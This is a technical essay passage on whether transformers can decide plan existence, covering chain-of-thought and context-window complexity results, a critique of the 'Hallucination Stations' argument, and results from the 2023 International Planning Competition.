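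A transformer that decides plan existence in general needs a chain of thought almost as long as the problem description, and the proof doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that an ordinary program can reproduce a transformer's chain of *t* tokens on an input of length *n* with memory proportional to *t* + log *n*, by storing the tokens and recomputing each pass as needed. The Turing machine encoding turns a computation on *m* tape cells into a planning task whose description is about *m* log *m* long. If a transformer could decide plan existence with *n*^0.99 tokens, a program could therefore carry out any computation on *m* cells in asymptotically less memory, which the space hierarchy theorem rules out.

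### Where the reply stops

The chain-of-thought reply refutes the claim that a deployed language model can solve only problems in TC0. For chains of polynomial length, the original conclusion that transformers cannot be general planners also depends on the conjecture that P ≠ PSPACE. The following table applies to a fixed transformer with logarithmic precision and to planning tasks that list their actions one by one.

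| Tokens before the answer | Problems it can solve | Can it decide plan existence? |
|---|---|---|
| none | within uniform TC0 | no, proven |
| proportional to log *n* | within L | no, proven |
| proportional to *n*^0.99 | within memory proportional to *n*^0.99 | no, proven |
| any polynomial in *n* | exactly P, for idealised attention | no, if P ≠ PSPACE |

Even a family with a separate transformer for each input length probably can't decide plan existence with polynomially many tokens. If it could, every problem in PSPACE would have polynomial-size circuits, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

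The power of a polynomial-length chain of thought depends on how the planning problem is posed. If the task gives action templates, plan existence is provably outside P, so polynomially many tokens are not enough even if P = PSPACE. If only plans of at most, say, *n*² actions count, a polynomial-length chain of thought can decide whether one exists if and only if P = NP. Such a plan takes few tokens to write down, and the difficulty is in finding it or confirming that none exists.

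A transformer could search all 2ⁿ states of a planning task with *n* propositions if it could write exponentially many tokens and still read every earlier token it needs.

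## Context length as working memory

The limit to problems in P applies to the number of tokens that a model writes. The context window, the stretch of recent tokens that the model can read when it produces the next one, is a separate quantity, and it can stay short while the text keeps growing. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that the window corresponds to memory. They consider transformers whose weights take up a constant number of bits, with a window proportional to some *s*(*n*) that is at least the input length *n*, and no limit on the number of tokens. Such transformers can decide exactly the problems that a Turing machine can decide with memory proportional to *s*(*n*):

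WINDOW[*s*(*n*)] = SPACE[*s*(*n*)].

Transformers with a polynomial window can therefore decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Since plan existence is in PSPACE, one set of weights can decide it for tasks of every size if the window grows polynomially with the task and the model can keep writing as long as it needs to. This theorem holds whether or not P = PSPACE.

The result is compatible with the limit to P. If a model never drops a token, its window must hold the whole text, so a polynomial window allows only polynomially many tokens. If the model can drop old tokens, later ones reuse their space, and the text can become exponentially long.

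### A tape that moves through a queue

In one direction of the proof, a Turing machine imitates the transformer by keeping the last *s* tokens on its tape, computing the next token in a scratch area of similar size, deleting the oldest token and repeating.

For the other direction, Li and Wang use Post machines. A Post machine has a finite number of internal states and a queue of symbols. At each step, it removes the symbol at the front and adds one at the back that depends on the removed symbol and the machine's current state. To imitate a Turing machine, it keeps the tape in the queue, with the cell under the head at the front. When the Turing machine's head writes a symbol and moves right, the Post machine adds that symbol to the back, and the next cell comes to the front.

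A sliding context window behaves in the same way, because each new token pushes the oldest one out. In Li and Wang's construction, each token records a tape symbol and the machine's internal state. To choose the next token, the transformer needs the symbol in the oldest token and the state in the newest. The earlier machine that checks for an even number of a's shows how this works. On the input "aa" with a window of three tokens, the run takes three passes:

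| Pass | Symbols in the window, oldest first | State in the newest token | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, a, □ | even | □, odd |
| 2 | a, □, □ | odd | □, even |
| 3 | □, □, □ | even | □, yes |

The network needs only one layer with one attention head. A positional code gives the token exactly *s* − 1 places back the highest score, so attention copies that token's symbol, and the feed-forward step looks up the machine's rule. Only the positional code has to change for a longer input. Because a Turing machine can run any program written on its tape, a single network of this kind can run any program in its prompt.

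Moving the head left takes many tokens because the cell to its left is near the back of the queue. The machine has to copy almost the whole queue, one symbol at a time, to bring that cell to the front. Imitating *t* steps of a Turing machine with *s* cells can therefore take about *t* · *s* tokens.

### Several queues, and loops inside a token

In *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, Li and Wang (2025) reduce this overhead by using many queues of different lengths. They split the tape at the head into two stacks, so that moving the head shifts a symbol from one stack to the other. They spread each stack over several queues, with the cells nearest the head in the shortest.

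Suppose the tape has 10,000 cells and each stack uses queues of about 100 and 10,000 symbols. Going round the short queue takes about 100 tokens. Going round the long one takes about 10,000, but is needed only when the short queue fills up or runs empty, which happens at most about once in 100 moves. Each move therefore takes a few hundred tokens on average instead of up to 10,000. With more queues, the average falls to *s*ᶜ for any fixed *c* > 0. Every queue needs its own attention head, and each token holds one symbol from every queue.

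A transformer can also use fewer tokens by doing more work between them. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026), the network runs the same block of layers *L* times before it writes a token, and each run carries out one step of the queue machine. The intermediate results stay in the network's cache, which stores the numbers from earlier passes that attention reads. Both the window and the number of tokens shrink by a factor of *L*. The total serial work and cache size do not change, however, so looping moves the working memory out of the visible text without reducing it. The construction also assumes that the input is already in the cache in the right form, and the token counts leave out the work of putting it there.

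### Erasing and summarising

A model can also delete finished work before it slides out of the context window. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) gives the model three markers. One opens a train of thought, one separates the thoughts from their answer, and one closes the answer. When the closing marker appears, a fixed rule deletes the thoughts and the markers and leaves only the answer. Trains of thought can be nested like function calls. Savitch's method for deciding whether a plan exists nests its questions in the same way and keeps only a yes or no from each.

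Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer with this rule can simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine with *s* cells using total tokens proportional to *t* and a context proportional to *s*. The network writes one token per step. Once the text is more than twice as long as a description of the machine's current tape, the network writes out that description and the rule erases the rest. Each description of *s* tokens comes after at least about *s* tokens of new work, so the descriptions increase the total by only a constant factor.

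They tested the erasing rule on logical formulas, including quantified ones, which add "for all" and "for some" to satisfiability and are PSPACE-complete to evaluate. For quantified formulas with ten variables, the longest text the model had to keep fell from 151,661 tokens to 649. With a window of 2,048 tokens, small transformers trained to use the rule decided all the ten-variable test formulas correctly. On plain satisfiability, the same networks trained to use ordinary chain of thought instead were right half the time, no better than guessing. The researchers trained both kinds of network on traces of a known algorithm. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combines the erasing rule with a memory outside the context window.

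*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) studies models that write in segments and start each new segment from a summary of the last one. It proves the same bounds on tokens and context as Yang and colleagues, but for ordinary softmax attention with rounded numbers, if depth and width grow in proportion to log *s*. Brösamle and Eckstein also trained a 12-layer transformer to imitate a search algorithm on Sudoku puzzles that needed at most 4,096 tokens of reasoning. It solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which each took between one and nine million tokens. This worked because a hard Sudoku takes a longer search than an easy one but no more memory, so the segments could stay the same length.

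The next table compares the methods for *t* steps of a Turing machine with *s* cells, leaving out constant factors. The last column gives the window and the number of tokens for a million steps with 10,000 cells, using *c* = ½ and *L* = 100.

| Method | Window | Tokens written | Example (window; tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| chain of thought, nothing discarded | *n* + *t* | *t* | 1 million; 1 million |
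| erasing or summarising | *s* | *t* | 10,000; 1 million |
| sliding window, one queue | *s* | *t* · *s* | 10,000; 10 billion |
| sliding window, several queues | *s* | *t* · *s*ᶜ | 10,000; 100 million |
| several queues, *L* loops per token | *s*/*L* | *t* · *s*ᶜ/*L* | 100; 1 million |

These methods save memory, but none needs fewer tokens than plain chain of thought, up to a constant factor. The number of machine steps *t* appears in every row.

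### A window that cannot grow

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object to theorems of this kind because a deployed model has a window of fixed length. They argue that a result that lets the window grow with the input describes a family of models and does not show that any one of them can compute everything. In their view, the most important factor for a single model with fixed window and precision is how the surrounding software chooses which tokens to show it once the text no longer fits.

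They work this out for two simple cases. In the first, the software replaces the oldest part of the text with a short summary whenever the window fills up. The model then reads a long input once from beginning to end, and everything it retains from the earlier part must fit in one window. Such a system is a finite automaton, which cannot even check whether the two halves of an arbitrarily long text are the same. It also cannot decide, for tasks of every size, whether a plan exists, and this result does not depend on any unproven conjecture. The automaton can be enormous, though. A window of a million tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10 to the power 5,000,000 possible contents, and an ordinary computer with a fixed amount of memory is also a finite automaton.

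In the second case, the model always reads the first few tokens of a long text, and the software deletes the first token and adds the model's output at the end. The whole text, including the part outside the window, now serves as the queue. Cui and colleagues show that such a system has exactly the power of a Turing machine with memory proportional to the input length, even with a window of two tokens. Padding the planning task with blanks to about the square of its length provides enough memory for Savitch's method.

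If the model can add two tokens for each one it removes, the queue can grow and the memory limit disappears. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, built a system of this type that simulates a universal Turing machine using 2,027 rules. They concluded that Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001, with a suitable prompt and this method of adding and removing tokens, is a general-purpose computer.

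Cui and colleagues also point out that if the software can run arbitrary programs, for example in Python, the system can compute anything computable, whatever the transformer contributes. Claims about a transformer that uses tools are then largely about the tools.

### Forty propositions

The theorems do not specify the number of tokens, which can be very large for planning. A task with 40 propositions has up to 2⁴⁰ states, or about 1.1 × 10¹². Suppose at most one action applies in each state, as in the tasks that encode Turing machines, and the single path runs through every state. The model then needs to remember only the task, the current state and a counter, so a short window is enough, but it still has to take about 10¹² steps.

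At 100 tokens per second, a model writing one token per state would take about 350 years. Writing out all 40 propositions for every state would take 4.4 × 10¹³ tokens and about 14,000 years. A conventional program that handled a billion states per second would finish in 18 minutes, but each added proposition doubles its work too, and at 69 propositions it would need more than 18,000 years.

When several actions are applicable, the model has to search. With 40 propositions, an ordinary search needs 2⁴⁰ bits to record which states it has visited. That is 137 gigabytes on a computer, or a context window of about 10¹² tokens at one bit per token. Savitch's method needs about 4,800 bits in addition to the task description, but may require up to 2¹⁶⁴⁰ elementary checks, a number with 494 digits.

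Time is therefore the scarce resource for plan existence. At one bit per token, a million-token window can hold the pending subproblems of Savitch's method for tasks with up to 577 propositions, but the method would take too long to finish even on much smaller tasks. Every known algorithm for plan existence takes exponential time in the worst case, on any hardware.

A real model would probably make a mistake long before it ran out of time. If a single wrong token ruins the search, a 50% chance of finishing 1.1 × 10¹² tokens correctly requires an error rate of about one in 1.6 trillion. The Sudoku result gives a rough error rate for a trained network. If its eight failures came from random slips of this kind, the rate was between one in 12 million and one in 108 million. Even at the lower rate, the search would contain about 10,000 mistakes. Repeating each step and taking a majority vote would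 help if the mistakes were independent, but a network that goes wrong in one situation is likely to go wrong there again.

The constructions avoid this problem because their weights are chosen by hand to make every step exact. Li and Wang also assume that attention puts all its weight on the best match and that the positional code is chosen separately for each window length. Later work has weakened both assumptions. Zhou and Lu make the best score exceed all others by 256, so that in 32-bit arithmetic the other softmax weights round to exactly zero. Li and Mao (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding*, prove that sliding-window transformers need no positional code to compute everything a Turing machine can, because changes in the window reveal which token has just left it. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that rounding to the 16-bit format bfloat16 does no harm in their construction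 for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

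## Whether a constant cost per token rules out hard problems

A simpler argument, made without using circuits or memory bounds, is that a language model does the same amount of work for each token however hard the question is, and hard questions need a lot of work. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, is a prominent proponent. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he, Valmeekam and colleagues write that a system taking constant time per token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own".

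A footnote gives the example of asking a model whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. This question, like plan existence with function symbols, is only semidecidable, so a search for a proof may never end. The model will still answer it as quickly as any other yes-or-no question. In his talk slides, *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati adds that these models guess the answers to undecidable questions as fast as those to trivial ones, with no guarantee in either case.

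Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argues similarly in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He calls the reasoning of language models primitive because "the amount of computation that is spent per token produced is constant". He says the total computation is the size of the network times the number of tokens in the answer, whereas people spend longer on harder questions. He would prefer a system that searches for a good answer by optimisation before putting it into words, so that it could spend more computation on harder problems.

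### Constant steps, variable number of steps

LeCun's formula fixes the size of the network but not the number of tokens. A model stops when it produces an end marker, so it can write ten tokens for one question and a hundred thousand for another. Similarly, an ordinary computer's processor takes a bounded time for each instruction and solves harder problems by carrying out more instructions. Constant computation per step limits what a system can compute only if the number of steps is also limited, as when a model has to answer with its next token.

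Kambhampati and colleagues anticipate the chain-of-thought reply in the same footnote, saying that step-by-step prompts or training change the nature of the original prompt or training. This is a fair objection to prompts with worked examples, which also tell the model how to solve the problem. It is weaker against reasoning models, which write long chains of thought without such examples. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), Kambhampati's own group treats OpenAI's o1 as a new kind of model because its time and cost vary with the input. The group's remaining objections are that o1 is expensive and comes with no guarantees. Other work, such as *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) and *OckBench* (2025), also finds that reasoning models generally use more tokens on harder problems.

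The example in the footnote doesn't separate language models from other systems, since no algorithm answers every question of that kind. A theorem prover's advantage is that its "yes" comes with a proof, which is closer to what Kambhampati means by principled reasoning. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024), he says that a shortcut counts as reasoning only if the system can establish from first principles that its hunch is correct. This is a requirement for soundness, which doesn't depend on the time per token. A model that guesses a plan and then correctly writes out the state after each action has checked its guess in constant time per token.

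A fixed amount of computation per token limits what a model can answer immediately. SHA-1 is a standard function that turns any text into a scrambled string of 160 bits. Suppose a prompt asks for the result of applying it 500 times in a row, starting from "abc123". Each application has 80 rounds, and each round uses the result of the one before, so the task takes 40,000 sequential rounds. The model does the same amount of computation for its next token as it would to complete a well-known phrase, so if it has to start its answer at once, it will almost certainly have to guess.

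With chain of thought, the model can write down the intermediate values. One application takes about 1,200 hexadecimal digits, so 500 take about 600,000, which fits in a million-token window at one token per digit. Each digit requires only a small calculation. Writing it all out is extremely wasteful, since an ordinary computer does the same computation in less than a millisecond. Nobody has proved that the general task, with any text and any number of repetitions, has no shortcut.

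### The cost of one pass and of a whole response

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, turn the informal argument into a theorem. If a prompt has *N* tokens and the network holds *d* numbers for each, attention takes on the order of *N*² · *d* operations to compare every pair of tokens. They conclude from this that a language model cannot correctly carry out any task of higher complexity.

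They also measured the computation needed to run Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Every prompt of 17 tokens took exactly 109,243,372,873 operations, whether it asked for an explanation of renewable energy or posed a small algebra problem. This supports their claim that the number of operations doesn't depend on difficulty, but the count doesn't match their formula, *N*² · *d*, which gives less than 900,000 for 17 tokens and a model width of 3,072.

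The measured figure is almost exactly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each of the model's 3.2 billion parameters and each of the 17 tokens. This part of the cost grows in proportion to *N*. Sikka and Sikka mention such a term but drop it because *N* is usually much larger than *d*. In this model, the quadratic part exceeds the linear part only above about 37,000 tokens. The quadratic formula is therefore right for very long prompts, and the mismatch alone doesn't refute the argument.

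The more serious problem is that the figure covers a single forward pass, which produces one token. An explanation of renewable energy might take several hundred more. To add up a whole response, suppose the model reads a prompt of *N* tokens and then writes *T* tokens. It keeps its earlier results in a cache, so each new token requires two kinds of work:

- about 6.4 billion operations to run the token through all the parameters;
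- about 344,000 operations for each earlier token that attention compares it with (4 × the width of 3,072 × 28 layers).

On average, a token has (*N* + *T*)/2 earlier ones to look at, which gives

total ≈ 6.4 billion · (*N* + *T*) + 172,000 · (*N* + *T*)².

| Prompt tokens | Tokens written | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 6.6 trillion |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 13.5 trillion |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 92 trillion |
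| 1,000 | 100,000 | 2,400 trillion |

The longest response in the table takes about 360 times as many operations as the first token. The number of operations per token also grows, to about six times its starting value by the end of that response, because attention has to cover more text. As Tomlinson and colleagues note, the computation needed to generate reasoning tokens therefore grows faster than the number of tokens, even with a cache.

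If *T* is about *N*¹·⁵, the total grows like *N*³, which exceeds the limit of *N*² · *d*. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, *T* would be about a million tokens. A long enough response exceeds any other polynomial limit in the same way.

### Three examples of supposedly impossible tasks

Sikka and Sikka's first example is to list every string of *k* tokens from a set of *n* tokens. The list has *n*ᵏ strings, so its length grows exponentially with *k*. With two tokens and *k* = 20, it has 1,048,576 strings and takes about 21 million tokens to write. Any system would have to write that many, and the computation in each pass is easy, because getting from one string to the next is like adding 1 to a binary number. Counting the strings doesn't require listing them, since the answer is 2²⁰, which takes a few multiplications, although Sikka and Sikka claim that a model can't say how many there are either.

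Matrix multiplication is their next example. The schoolbook method multiplies two *n* × *n* matrices in about *n*³ steps, but this is not a lower bound on the problem. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about *n*²·⁸¹ steps, and faster ones exist. Nobody has proved that the problem requires substantially more than *n*² steps.

Even the schoolbook method of multiplying matrices stays within the paper's own limit. The two matrices have 2*n*² entries, so the prompt has at least that many tokens. For *n* = 100, that is at least 20,000 tokens, and *N*² · *d* with Llama's width is about 1.2 trillion operations, while the schoolbook method needs one million multiplications. Sikka and Sikka measure the work by the side of the matrix but the limit by the length of the prompt, which makes the task look harder than it is. The same applies to their example of finding the shortest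 paths between all pairs of points in a network, at least if the prompt lists every distance.

Their third example concerns AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks. They argue that one agent can't reliably check another's work because checking is often harder than doing. They illustrate this with the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They say an agent must compare about 10¹⁷ routes to confirm that a proposed route through 20 cities is the shortest. But an exact method known since 1962 finds the shortest route in about *n*² · 2ⁿ steps, or roughly 420 million for 20 cities, by storing the best way to visit each subset of cities. Anyone who can find the shortest route can also check a proposed one by comparing lengths, so checking is no harder than solving in this case.

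Sikka and Sikka also state that if a task takes about *n*³ steps, checking its solution generally takes at least as long. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices is a counterexample. To check whether *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, one can pick a random list *r* of 0s and 1s and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes about 3*n*² multiplications. If *C* is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so repeating the check with 20 random lists misses an error less than once in a million. For *n* = 1,000, the 20 checks take 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for computing the product by the standard method.

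Checking that a written plan works is easy, but checking that no plan exists is as hard as deciding whether one exists. Kambhampati also doubts that language models can check their own answers, though he accepts that checking is often computationally easier than solving. He thinks this is irrelevant to a system that only retrieves plausible guesses.

### What the time hierarchy theorem proves

The theorem in *Hallucination Stations* states that if a prompt of *N* tokens contains a task of complexity "*O*(*n*³) or higher", where *n* is smaller than *N*, a language model or an agent based on one will "unavoidably hallucinate" in its response. Strictly, *O*(*n*³) is an upper bound, which easy tasks also satisfy, so the theorem needs a lower bound instead.

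The proof relies on Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns's 1965 time hierarchy theorem, which Le and colleagues also use. The theorem implies, for example, that some problems are solvable in *n*³ steps but not in *n*². Its proof, like that of the space hierarchy theorem, constructs such a problem for the purpose. It doesn't show that matrix multiplication, the travelling salesperson problem or any other given task is one of those hard problems. Each task needs its own lower bound, and such bounds are rare.

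This is true even of plan existence for tasks that list their actions. If it took only *n*¹·⁹ steps, the Turing machine encoding would let a program find the answer to any computation on *m* memory cells in roughly *m*¹·⁹ steps. A 2025 theorem by Ryan Williams shows that a computation of *t* steps needs only about √*t* memory, so roughly *m*⁰·⁹⁵ cells would be enough, which contradicts the space hierarchy theorem. Plan existence therefore needs nearly *n*² steps on a Turing machine. Current methods seem unable to prove a much higher bound, and nearly *n*² is still within Sikka and Sikka's limit. Planning from action templates would have been a better example, because it provably takes more than polynomial time.

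Even if a lower bound were proven, a model would still answer some prompts correctly, as Sikka and Sikka acknowledge. But they count these correct answers as hallucinations too, because in their view the model did not carry out the task correctly. On that definition, no test of the model's answers could count against the theorem.

The limit of *N*² · *d* overstates what a single pass can compute. The cup puzzle needs only one simple step per swap, but a single pass probably cannot solve it for lists of every length. The operation count doesn't show this because most of the operations run in parallel. For a whole response, however, the limit is too strict.

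### Reasoning models and token budgets

Sikka and Sikka leave a rigorous analysis of reasoning models for later work, but say they don't expect such models to escape the limit. One reason they give is that the model still does the same amount of computation for each token, while a single reasoning step may require more. But by Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem on chain of thought, for any problem in P, some idealised transformer can divide the work into steps small enough for one forward pass.

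Their other reason is sounder, which is that token budgets are far smaller than many complex tasks require. A fixed budget does cap the total computation. In the table above, a model that may write at most 100,000 tokens after a prompt of 1,000 can't perform more than 2,400 trillion operations, whatever the question, so it can't do a task that provably needs more.

This idea leads to a correct version of the theorem. The hierarchy theorem implies that deciding whether a given program accepts a given input within *n*³ steps takes close to *n*³ steps, where *n* is the combined length of the program and the input. A Turing machine can simulate a response of *T* tokens in about (*n* + *T*)² steps, so a response that solves this task needs close to *n*¹·⁵ tokens. If the token budget grows only in proportion to the prompt, every transformer of this kind gets infinitely many instances wrong. Le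 and colleagues' hierarchy for chain of thought gives a similar but sharper result. The limit applies to any system that has to finish within a fixed number of steps, including an ordinary computer with a time limit.

Sikka and Sikka also cite a paper from Apple in which reasoning models fail on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles. These failures can occur because the answer is too long to write out. At five tokens per move, a limit of 100,000 tokens allows 20,000 moves, which is enough for 14 disks but not for 15. The software developer Simon Willison also notes that such puzzles can grow until models run out of output tokens. But the Apple researchers also report that, beyond a certain difficulty, models spent less effort even though they had tokens left, which a token limit can't explain.

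A limit on what a model can compute in a single pass applies only weakly to agents, because they call a model repeatedly and many can run programs. An agent that has to multiply two large matrices can write and run a short program to do it. Sikka and Sikka themselves say that several language models working together can achieve more than one can, although their theorem also covers agents.

### The debate in January 2026

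The paper attracted little attention until Wired featured it in January 2026, about six months after publication. The online magazine Futurism then ran a headline that claimed more than the theorem does, *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* (Landymore). The article noted that the paper had not been peer reviewed and that Vishal Sikka, who wrote it with his son Varin, was a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. A week after the Wired article, a report on another company's agents, as summarised in Briefly's *ServiceNow boasts of better bots thanks to experience*, described the paper as casting doubt on whether agents can carry out multi-step tasks or check that a task was done correctly.

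*Hallucination Stations* doesn't show that a constant cost per token rules out hard problems, since a fixed cost per pass doesn't limit how many passes an agent may take. A commenter on Lobsters, a forum for programmers, objected that the proof makes the same mistake as the intuition it is meant to support. The paper lists booking travel, paying for goods and filing taxes among the uses of agents, but gives no lower bound for any of them.

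Agents may still be unreliable at such tasks for other reasons. In their 2024 paper on o1, Valmeekam and colleagues note that earlier language models failed even on problems with three blocks. Three blocks can be arranged in only 13 ways, and even a small model performs billions of operations in one forward pass, so a shortage of computation can't explain those failures.

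## Whether any planner is fully general

Premise 3 defines a general planner as a system that answers correctly on every classical planning problem, whatever its domain and size. The definition sets no time limit, so a program that searches every reachable state meets it.

If P ≠ PSPACE, no algorithm decides plan existence in polynomial time. Every correct algorithm then exceeds any polynomial time limit on infinitely many tasks, and a planner that must stop at the limit leaves those tasks unanswered. If the limit is the same for all tasks, such as half an hour, failure is certain even if P = PSPACE, because a long enough task description takes more than half an hour to read. So no system with a practical time limit can satisfy premise 3, whether it is a transformer, a search program or a person. Systems still differ greatly in how soon they begin to fail and in how they fail.

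### LAMA and the 2023 planning competition

The International Planning Competition, which has compared planners since 1998, gave each planner in its 2023 classical tracks 8 GiB of memory and 30 minutes per task, or 5 minutes in the track that rewarded speed (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024, *The 2023 International Planning Competition*). Eight GiB is 2³⁶ bits, so a planner that used one bit to mark each state as visited could cover all the states of a task with 36 propositions. The 40-proposition task discussed earlier would need 16 times as much memory.

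Planners can solve far larger tasks than this because they examine only a small part of the state space. LAMA, which won the competition in 2008, is a well-known example. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) describes a search that keeps queues of states it has reached but not yet explored. The search repeatedly removes a promising state, finds the states that the available actions lead to, and adds those to the queues.

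One of LAMA's two measures of promise counts the *landmarks* still to be achieved from a state, which are conditions that hold at some point in every plan. For example, if a box has to go to another city and only planes travel between cities, the box must be at the airport at some point. Deciding whether a proposition is a landmark is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, so LAMA relies on the landmarks it can find with little computation.

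When LAMA reaches a goal state, it traces its recorded steps back to the initial state and returns them as a plan. It reports that there is no plan only when the queues are empty, which means that no reachable state is left to explore. After finding a plan, it looks for cheaper ones. It ranks states by

*w* · *h* + *g*,

where *g* is the cost of reaching the state, *h* is the estimated cost from there to the goal, and *w* is a weight that LAMA lowers from one search to the next. A high weight finds some plan quickly, and a lower one pays more attention to cost. In an example on a grid, a search with weight 2 finds a path of cost 6, and a fresh search with weight 1.5 finds the best path, of cost 5.

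In 2023, the organisers ran LAMA as a baseline on seven new domains. The satisficing track didn't require lowest-cost plans. Each solved task there earned the cost of a reference plan divided by the cost of the planner's own plan, so a perfect solution scored 1. In the optimal track, a task counted only if the planner found a lowest-cost plan. Ragnarok, which combines several planners, won that track.

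| Domain | Tasks Ragnarok solved optimally | LAMA's satisficing score | Best satisficing score of any planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding | 8 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Labyrinth | 8 | 1.0 | 14.1 |
| Quantum circuits | 13 | 17.9 | 19.7 |
| Recharging robots | 14 | 13.2 | 14.0 |
| Ricochet robots | 17 | 9.8 | 15.3 |
| Rubik's Cube | 10 | 12.2 | 14.2 |
| Slitherlink | 7 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Total | 77 | 68.8 | 71.9 |

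Taitler and colleagues don't give the number of tasks, but they say every domain had the same number. A score of 19.7 in one domain requires at least 20 tasks, so the satisficing track had at least 140. LAMA therefore earned at most 49% of the possible points, and the winner at most 51%. By the same reasoning, the optimal track had at least 119 tasks, of which Ragnarok solved at most 65%.

Some of these failures have nothing to do with complexity. The Rubik's Cube tasks require actions whose effects depend on the situation, and half of the 22 planners in the optimal track had little or no support for them. Other planners did well in one domain and failed in another, such as the one that scored 14.1 on Labyrinth and zero on the quantum circuits. This unevenness explains why 25 of the 65 entries were self-described portfolios, which divide the available time among several methods or choose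 one to suit the task.

The percentages also depend on which tasks the organisers chose. Taitler and colleagues warn that seven domains cannot represent all possible tasks. Fišer and Pommerening (2023) ask readers of their results slides, *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks*, not to treat the winners as the state of the art and the other entries as obsolete.

### Restrictions that make planning easy

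Bylander's proof of PSPACE-completeness needs actions that can both add and delete propositions. He also looked for restrictions on actions that make planning easy. Bäckström and Jonsson, in *Upper and Lower Time and Space Bounds for Planning*, list three cases from his analysis in which a program can decide plan existence in polynomial time:

- Actions never delete anything and never require a proposition to be false. An action that has become applicable stays applicable, so the planner can carry out every action it can until nothing new becomes true, and then check the goal.
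- Actions have no preconditions. The planner can work backwards from the goal, starting with a last action that doesn't undo any part of it. Earlier actions are free to undo whatever this last action achieves, so the planner can drop those parts of the goal and repeat the step.
- Each action changes a single proposition and never requires a proposition to be false. One can rearrange any plan so that all the additions come before all the deletions, because extra true propositions never block an action.

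Bäckström and Jonsson prove that planning is hard under every other combination of limits on the number of preconditions and effects and on whether they are positive or negative. No algorithm solves any of these cases in time subexponential in either the number of propositions or the number of actions, unless the exponential time hypothesis is false. This conjecture, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, says that deciding the satisfiability of formulas with three-part clauses takes time exponential in the number of variables. The result holds even when each action adds one proposition and has one precondition, which may require a proposition to be false.

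Blocksworld, in the encoding used earlier, satisfies none of the three conditions. Moving the red block from the table onto the blue one changes three propositions and deletes two of them. But a planner can turn any STRIPS task into an easy one by ignoring the delete lists, then use the length of a plan for the simplified task to estimate the distance to the goal in the original. LAMA's second heuristic works this way.

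In the three-block problem, the estimate is exactly right, because the simplified task also takes three actions, one for each block. But the simplified task allows a wrong order. If the blue block moves onto the green one first, the green block still counts as clear because nothing deletes that fact, so it can then move to the table. LAMA therefore uses the simplified plan as a guide and searches for the real plan among the real states.

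Finding a *shortest* plan is hard even without deletions. Bäckström and Jonsson show that finding one takes exponential time, under the same hypothesis, when each action has at most one precondition and adds at most one proposition. The heuristic that LAMA adapts therefore uses a simplified plan that may be longer than necessary.

### One domain at a time

A single domain can be easy even if its actions satisfy none of Bylander's restrictions. Blocksworld is the standard example. A planner can always find some plan in polynomial time by first putting blocks on the table, but finding a shortest plan is NP-hard. If the planner leaves alone the blocks that are already in their final position, its plan is at most twice as long as the shortest, because every other block has to move at least once and the planner moves it at most twice.

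In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a maze to marked squares and cannot pull them. Deciding whether a Sokoban puzzle has a solution is PSPACE-complete. A planner built only for Sokoban therefore faces the same worst-case limit as a planner for all domains.

The competition's learning track tested planners on ten domains with 90 tasks each. Seipp and Segovia-Aguas (2023), in *IPC 2023*, describe a simple strategy that solves every task in all of them except Sokoban. They also report LAMA's results as a baseline, using the satisficing track's score for plan quality. In some domains, the guarantee in this table is only their hypothesis.

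| Domain | Job | Guarantee possible in polynomial time | LAMA's score out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | point instruments and take images | at most 6 times the best plan | 87.3 |
| Miconic | carry passengers in a lift | at most twice the best plan | 84.4 |
| Blocksworld | rebuild towers of blocks | at most twice the best plan | 47.9 |
| Sokoban | push boxes to their places | none known | 37.7 |
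| Spanner | collect spanners and tighten nuts | best plan (hypothesis) | 30.0 |
| Floortile | paint a floor in two colours | at most twice the best plan (hypothesis) | 12.0 |

The Blocksworld score shows how much good estimates can reduce the search. Each task is worth at most one point, so LAMA solved at least 48 tasks. Only 30 were in the easy group, which went up to 30 blocks, so at least 18 of the solved tasks had 35 blocks or more. Thirty-five blocks can form more than 10⁴⁰ single towers, and LAMA could have visited only a tiny fraction of these arrangements in half an hour.

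LAMA scored worse on Spanner than on Sokoban, although Spanner can be solved simply by picking up enough spanners. A worker walks down a corridor to a gate, collecting spanners along the way, and then tightens the loose nuts. Each spanner breaks after one use, and the worker cannot walk back. LAMA probably fails because its estimate ignores the facts that actions make false, so one spanner seems to be enough for every nut, and the search keeps sending the worker to the gate too early. Floortile has similar dead ends, because the robots cannot cross tiles that they have painted.

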